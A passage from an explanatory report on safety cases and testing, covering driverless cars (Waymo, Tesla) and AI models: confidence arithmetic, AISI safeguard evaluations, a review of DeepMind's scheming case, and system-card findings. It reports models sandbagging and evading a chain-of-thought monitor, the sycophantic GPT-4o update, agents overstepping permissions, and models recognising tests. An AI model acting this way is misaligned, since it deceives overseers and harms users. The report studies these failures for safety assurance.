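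The company can add a fallback that makes those cars slow down as soon as they detect heavy rain and stop at the next safe place. If only one collision in 100 is serious at the lower speed, the car can miss up to 23% of pedestrians, because 5 × 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.0115. Twelve trials without a miss would support that limit at 95% confidence. Reducing exposure and severity has cut the number of trials needed from 2,600 to 12, but the company now also needs evidence for the 5% and one-in-100 figures.

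| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Heavy rain after dark |
| Assumed behaviour | Misses every pedestrian |
| Decision | Start no trips; cars already out slow down and stop |
| Evidence | 12 clean low-speed trials, plus weather and speed data |
| Residual risk | Up to 0.0115 serious crashes a year, accepted by a named manager |
| Reopen the entry if | Cars drive more than 25,000 miles a year in the condition |

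The entry for an untested condition should be specific about the driving situation and the severity of failure. *When and How Severely* (2026), which examines how much sensor noise AI driving models can tolerate, finds that a single limit for all situations was needlessly strict in four of six scenarios. It also recommends a separate limit on severe failures, because two conditions with the same average error can differ in how often the error is dangerous.

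A fallback that looks sensible can be wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on. Slowing down helps with a pedestrian in the rain, but a car facing deep water has to stop. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix.

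### Limits in software and limits in the manual

An exclusion reduces risk only if something keeps the car from driving in the excluded conditions. Whether a condition is excluded can also depend on how the developer writes the operational design domain (ODD). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes in a common industry format. A restrictive ODD excludes anything the developer doesn't mention, while a permissive one includes it. If nobody thought about heavy rain at night, the car may drive in it under a permissive ODD but not under a restrictive one.

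Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known case of a limit that the maker stated but did not enforce. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was for highways with controlled access, which have no crossing traffic, but the software let the driver use it on this road.

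The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, reported on the crash in 2017. It found that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time the NTSB said that Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used had contributed to the crash.

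Tesla told the investigators that such limits don't apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This argument has some merit, since the driver is legally responsible and can see things a map doesn't show. But it relies on the driver paying attention, and the NTSB argued that the design made it easy not to. The limit would also have been easy to enforce, because a car can use a map to check whether it is on a controlled-access highway. General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on roads the company had mapped. The other five carmakers replied formally to the recommendation, but in October 2021 the NTSB's chair wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not.

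In December 2023, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks for drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but didn't stop them from using it there. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse some of the changes. That October, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog, it opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system could recognise and respond to poor visibility. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 death at a junction and ordered it to pay $243 million.

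### How Waymo widened its domain

A driverless taxi company can't as easily make someone else responsible for keeping a car within its operating limits, since there is no driver to blame. The US government doesn't approve car designs in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company applying for deployment must describe the conditions its cars are designed to drive in, known as the operational design domain, and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. Since 2021, German law has required approval of the specific area where driverless vehicles will operate. Britain's 2024 Automated Vehicles Act sets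 the safety standard at that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than that of an average driver.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added cities one at a time, reaching 15 by November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that starts on closed courses and moves to public roads in phases. The company had driven on California freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

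Its published crash record covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a newer total of 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

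The comparison uses crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, which include crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 50 expected, but even six would be a reduction of 88%.

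The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, did its own study of Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Yet Waymo's own injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco, at 90%, than in either of the other cities. The two studies presumably differ in which crashes they count and which human drivers they compare with, so a figure for one city is much less reliable than the overall finding that Waymo crashes less often.

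This evidence is strong for ordinary driving on the streets Waymo serves but weak for anywhere else. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also has very little evidence about severe crashes when it starts in a new city. In Atlanta, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had none. Waymo's table shows this as a 100% reduction, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

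### What went wrong on the freeways

The freeway service ran into trouble within six months of its public launch, and always around roadworks or police.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
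| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its software, and starts to resume freeway trips on the 25th |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

The account of the spring events comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). According to the report, the May incidents happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The June update addressed both problems.

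*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn incidents. In one, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department's restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but there is no final fix yet. It continues to test on freeways with specialists in the cars.

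Without the freeway mileage before and after June, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update lowered the rate of these incidents, but it didn't solve the problem. The incidents also came in clusters, with seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Every car runs much the same software, so the incidents are not independent trials.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. Even if the eleven closed-lane entries without a collision were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per entry would be 24%. That is too high to be reassuring when people may be working in the lane.

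### Can anyone list the unknown hazards?

This approach is limited because a hazard log contains only what somebody thought of. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Hardly any engineer would have listed that situation in advance. Adding more entries doesn't help much, because the list has no natural end.

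Koopman accepts that some hazards will be missed and wants developers to plan for finding them. His method uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, with thresholds that the developer sets before release. For example, the claim that a car stops properly for school buses might have a limit on illegal passes per 10,000 encounters. If the cars exceed the limit, the claim is false regardless of the crash record, and the developer has to act. An indicator can detect a fault that nobody imagined, because using it doesn't require knowing the cause.

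Field monitoring found a hazard in Waymo's cars that no hazard analysis had predicted. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and this interacted badly with an older feature that stops the cars from blocking buses. As a result, some cars began to drive on while a school bus still had its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo started installing a fix 44 days after that case, and no child was hurt.

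The thresholds should be fixed in advance. An agreed limit on illegal passes would have left much less to argue about in the events that followed. In December 2025, Waymo judged its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after the fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update was complete.

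In at least one of those later cases, the car responded correctly but its human fallback made a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which is relevant to whether Waymo is safer than people but doesn't make the claim about school buses true.

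### Rare and severe failures

Monitoring works for illegal passes of school buses because the cars meet buses constantly and most illegal passes hurt nobody, so the company gets many warnings before a disaster. Koopman gives an example where monitoring fails. Suppose a fleet has one dangerous surprise per million miles and tests for a billion miles.

- If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times during the test. The developer can find and fix nearly all of them.
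- If there are 100,000 kinds, each comes up once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those improves the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

The two fleets look the same at the start and can be distinguished only by how quickly fixes improve them. At Waymo's mid-2026 rate of four million miles a week, driving 100 billion miles would take about 480 years.

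The crash record doesn't supply the missing evidence. Waymo's 271 million miles have only now come close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, so the record is barely long enough to support any conclusion about deaths, and it provides almost no evidence about a crash that kills ten people.

Some severe events have milder precursors that a developer can track. For example, it can count how often its cars enter closed lanes long before one of them kills a road worker. But a severe failure with no milder version gives no warning, so neither a hazard log nor an indicator will catch it before it happens. A developer can only limit the damage in advance, for instance by lowering speeds or installing new software on a few cars first. Even then, a small group of cars can miss rare situations. Fifty cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would need about 40 years to encounter a situation that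 arises once in 100 million miles, while the whole fleet would encounter it within six months.

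## How should a safety case present evidence that has gaps?

A safety case should explain why a system is safe enough overall, whereas a hazard log only lists what might go wrong. The safety case should also show where evidence is missing. Listing the gaps isn't enough, since people signed the Nimrod's safety case even though it listed open hazards. Safety case writers also need rules for what happens to a gap once someone has found it.

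### A small safety case

A safety case has four main parts. A *claim* is a statement that may be true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. The *context* specifies the system and use that the claims are about.

A simplified safety case for the controller with 100 cells might look like this:

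| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Version 4 of the controller, on its own hardware, in ordinary use with no attackers |
| Top claim | It fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs |
| Claim A | It never fails in the 97 proved cells (evidence: the verifier's results) |
| Claim B | It fails on at most 0.3% of inputs in the other three cells (evidence: 1,000 trials without a failure) |
| Claim C | Those three cells account for at most 3% of use (evidence: operating records from June to August) |
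| Argument | 0.03 × 0.003 = 0.00009, just under 1 in 10,000 |

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Suppose a reviewer notices that all the operating records come from the summer, when the controller may enter the three cells less often than in cold weather. Claim C and the top claim have then lost their support, even though nobody has shown that Claim C is false.

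The authors can try to resolve the defeater by collecting winter records. If the three cells account for only 2% of winter use, the reviewer's worry was unfounded, and the authors keep it in the document along with the answer. If the share is 6%, the reviewer was right and the bound doubles to 0.00018, so the engineers have to change something. Another 1,000 clean trials would halve the bound in Claim B and bring the total back to 0.00009.

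The authors can instead narrow the claim by restricting the context to temperatures above 5°C and adding a monitor that shuts the controller down below that. They then need to add claims that the thermometer works and that shutting down is safe.

They can also accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*, but only if they can show that being wrong would do little harm. Even if the controller spent all its time in the three cells, the 1,000 clean trials would still bound its failure rate at 3 in 1,000. A manager can reasonably accept that rate if a failure stops a conveyor belt for a minute, but shouldn't if it could drop a load on somebody.

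### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, complain that the smaller claims in a safety case often only suggest the larger one. They want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. When a step depends on an extra condition, they write it down as a *side-claim*, which needs its own support. The controller's case needs at least two side-claims, one that the 100 cells cover every possible input and another that the proof applies to the installed software. A reader could easily miss these assumptions if they weren't written down.

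Bloomfield and Rushby separate what was measured from what it means. "The controller passed 1,000 trials" is a measured claim, while "it fails on at most 0.3% of inputs" is the useful conclusion. They point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the measured claim has to specify that the passes were consecutive and that no other trials failed.

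To judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C, they ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure, which dates back to wartime codebreaking, is

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an invented example in which correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and faulty software passes 33% of the time. A pass is weak evidence here because it is only three times as likely from correct software as from faulty software. This is partly because the program that marks the results is unreliable. If the developers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the figures become 99.5% and 13%, and the ratio rises to about 7.5, which makes the tests much better evidence.

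Assurance 2.0 has a demanding standard for open doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasibility*. The authors don't have to be certain, but they must be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, the rules work roughly like this:

1. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates.
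2. If the investigation shows that the doubt is mistaken, the claim regains its support, and the doubt stays on record with the answer.
3. If the doubt is correct, the authors must change the argument, and perhaps the system.
4. If the flaw is insignificant, they may instead accept it openly as a residual doubt.

The fourth rule is the easiest to abuse, so it comes with a test. Whoever writes the safety case has to consider how likely they are to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the consequences could be if they did. A doubt that poses a significant risk by itself can never be residual. Minor doubts are acceptable only in limited numbers, because they add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from an automatic code checker might be fine, but not a hundred.

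### How doubt adds up

Confidence falls quickly in a long argument. Suppose the top claim depends on six steps, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The steps may not be independent, since one mistaken assumption can affect several of them. But the chance that at least one step is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 6 × 5% = 30%. So the assessors can be at least 70% confident that all six steps are right, however the steps are linked. Their confidence is 70% if no two steps can be wrong together, and 95% if all six doubts are about the same possible mistake.

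*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and under either rule, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% in each.

One claim was that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires the company to detect a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), revise its safety case within five days (81%) and take the system offline within one more day (56%). Multiplying the three figures gives 22% confidence in the claim. The doubts about the three steps add up to 115%, so the other rule, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gives no minimum confidence above zero.

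In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two rules for general use, because the rules ignore why an argument has several branches. Take three supporting claims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be true, and may be linked in any way | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All three must be true, and are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
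| Each covers a different third of the possible situations | Average of the three | 85% |
| Each is an independent reason to believe the conclusion | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

A confidence figure is therefore meaningless unless the safety case shows how the parts were combined. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right for the company with a week to act, because each stage depends on the one before.

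The new rules for combining confidence can also give misleading results. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The rules then require multiplying this by the 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent and adequate, which gives about 90%. Adding good evidence has therefore lowered confidence below the 95% from testing alone. If only the independence of the methods is in doubt, that 95% should still hold.

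### Are the numbers too precise?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They made small changes to the methods' own examples and showed that every method could produce an implausible result. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one such result, for an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

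Averaging confidence across the claims in a safety case can hide a serious gap. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%, even though the hazard covered by that one claim is probably uncontrolled. The decimal point also makes the average look more precise than its inputs, which are mostly opinions.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that no serious defeater remains open. A claim at 5% confidence would have stopped the process before anyone took an average. This is a good answer for a claim at 5%, but a weaker one at 80%, because assessors might well accept that claim as true. Suppose a safety case makes 20 claims, each that engineers have controlled a different hazard, with 19 claims at 99% confidence and one at 80%. The average is 98%, but if the system will face all 20 hazards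 during its life and the claims are independent, the chance that every hazard is under control is only 66%.

They also defend using numbers by arguing that words can mislead as badly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. In their 2024 paper, they write that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that the purpose is to compare arguments, or parts of the same argument. This seems right, because the arithmetic helps find the weakest step and shows how demanding a long argument is, but a total of 95% is a poor reason to deploy a system.

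Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective by asking a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Each copy estimated how likely a defeater was to hold, saw a summary of the panel's answers, and could revise its estimate over up to five rounds. The panel put seven of the eight defeaters at between 62% and 73%, and put the other, that models might scheme to get around the developers' fine-tuning, at 19%. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model also miss the same things. On a set of forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, but nobody has a comparable set of known answers for checking its estimates of defeaters.

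A cruder measure is to count how many defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 7|10 means that seven of ten have been resolved. This score doesn't distinguish a trivial open defeater from a fatal one, and safety case authors can improve it by adding defeaters that are easy to answer.

### Templates for AI models

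In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models, and researchers at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable of the harm in question. The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the claims that, even without safeguards, the model would not give real help to attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

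Barrett and colleagues used this template for their work on confidence, and they propose several rounds of challenge. The team writing the case first looks for its own mistakes, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on the case then challenge it, followed by outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. To decide which defeaters to address first, the team considers how much each one would reduce confidence, whether it breaks the logic, how likely it is to hold, and how much work it would take to settle.

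An inability argument stops working once an AI model is capable enough to be dangerous. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. AISI and several collaborators wrote an example of such a case in 2025, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how its test results lead to a release decision. Testers try to get around the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer feeds the results into a model of how many people would give up when faced with that much effort, along with estimates of how dangerous the AI is and who might misuse it. The developer compares the resulting risk estimate with a limit.

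As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse an AI system for a serious attack, and its full help would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards, that is 0.1 extra attacks a year. The testers need 50 hours to get around the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only 1 person in 20 would persist that long, which reduces the figure to 0.005. If the limit is 0.01, the developer can release the system. Then somebody publishes a way around the safeguards that takes two hours, and half of the 1,000 would persist that long. The risk rises to 0.05, five times the limit, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

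AISI's example includes continued testing after release, or payments to people who report attacks, so that the developer notices changes. This is much better than publishing a test score without stating its consequences. The weakest number is the share of people who would persist with an attack, because testers can measure how long an attack takes them but not how determined a real attacker would be.

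### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
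2. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this case by a team of six people outside DeepMind. They each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then worked out for itself how the model could cause harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters, and weighed the test evidence. Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

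The reviewers' best objection is to the first step. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause this, without anyone hiding anything. Their other example is weaker because it falls below their own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In that case, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

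They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm. It also doesn't specify whether the "model" includes tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" covers all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. These gaps in the context make the top claim impossible to check.

The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably match the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks the stealth it would need in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had itself listed some reasons its case might fail and judged that the case would hold for the near future anyway, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

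Some of this criticism may be too strict. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had written it as research. They praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing an AI model. Bloomfield was on the review team, and several of the faults are departures from Assurance 2.0's notation. But the missing definition of harm and the CrowdStrike example would be problems in any notation.

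Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm, and describe the system and where people will use it. Developers should also identify the weakest parts of the argument and let trusted reviewers see confidential evidence under controlled access. Reviewers should analyze the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that the developer's analysis doesn't limit what they look for. Team members who tried scoring the evidence with measures like the one from wartime codebreaking found that the exercise helped them think, but that the results were not directly useful. This is consistent with using such scores to inform a decision but not to settle it.

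### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases generally leave out most of what made the method work in other industries. Aircraft engineers base their argument that an engine is safe on the decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests are one part of that argument. AI developers tend to finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong.

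The York researchers want the work to start before training, with a list of hazards, and to continue until the developer withdraws the model. Developers would first try to remove each hazard, then reduce it, and then have a named *risk owner* decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In one of their examples, a model has learned facts relevant to chemical or biological weapons, and there is too much training data to remove them all. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records who accepted the remaining risk.

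Advocates of AI safety cases often cite their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this track record is evidence for the method those industries used, so developers who drop the method can't rely on it. Their argument is strong, but their own proposal uses a record of careful decisions as evidence, and such a record is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine. Engineers understand how an engine's design makes it safe, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how training makes a model safe. Assurance 2.0 has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which no developer has for a large language model.

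### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to show that a system is safe will usually find reasons to think so. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues accepted much of this criticism, warning, for example, that a developer might test a model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it.

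One proposal is to have other people work towards the opposite aim, as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer do in court, so that the two sides' biases largely cancel out. This comparison is too favourable to AI companies, because the developer both holds the evidence and makes the decision. In court, both lawyers can examine the evidence, and the judge belongs to neither side.

Even so, outside reviewers can find problems that insiders miss. The DeepMind reviewers had mostly public documents and spent about four person-months, yet they found a serious counterexample to a central claim. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier outside review of a missile defence system, in which reviewers found that the system might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Two examples can't establish how often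 this happens. The independence also has to be real; the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off without reading the reports.

Searching for defeaters helps because each doubt that is written down needs a written answer, but the team writing the safety case may record only the doubts it can answer. That team has less control over a counter-case, because a separate team writes it and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Leveson similarly recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers took this approach. But people whose job is to find faults may exaggerate small ones, so somebody outside both teams should decide which faults matter.

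A safety case also needs updating after release, especially for AI models. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are trying to improve several of the abilities that DeepMind's case depends on the model lacking. A promise of periodic review is easy to postpone, so the reviewers want the case to specify what would make it invalid, much as Koopman's safety performance indicators do for driverless cars. The controller's safety case could include a condition that it lapses if the three undecided cells account for more than 3% of use in any month, and the controller's software could check this automatically.

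## Why can an AI model pass its safety tests and fail in use?

A language model is harder to test than a controller because its behaviour depends on so much besides the model. Once installed, a controller responds to the same measurements in much the same way as it did in testing. A language model accepts any text, and its answers change with the instructions a company gives it, the tools it can use and the people it talks to. Developers test some of these arrangements, but users then create others that haven't been tested.

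The same model can fail more than twice as often when it has a longer list of tasks or fewer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives two examples. In one test, Astra worked through a series of office tasks and had to infer what each task allowed. It overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. In another test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, in 18.8% of runs. That fell to 8.0% when its instructions explained when to ask for approval.

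### How hard the testers try

A model also looks less capable than it is if testers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities, which specialists call *under-elicitation*. It might do better with different instructions, more time or extra training.

One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Experts score 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. The model's real knowledge is probably between these two figures, and OpenAI uses the higher one to be cautious.

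A test can also miss a capability by ending too soon. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment is evidence that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it tends to do so on its own. Still, OpenAI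 concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

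OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the new version did generally well on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The company's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

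The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault, because people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Training and the trial both relied on users' approval, so they shared a weakness, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units shared a software error.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the GPT-4o update because of a few testers' impressions, even though its test scores were good. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates, and OpenAI doesn't report how often these turn out to be unfounded. But the company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had no release test for it, so the good scores were no evidence that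 the update wasn't sycophantic. It could have delayed the update long enough to find out what was bothering the testers.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to its hands-on testers' judgment. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

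### Models that recognise tests

Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model reads the transcript and classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
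| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

Many of the clues that a conversation was a test were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

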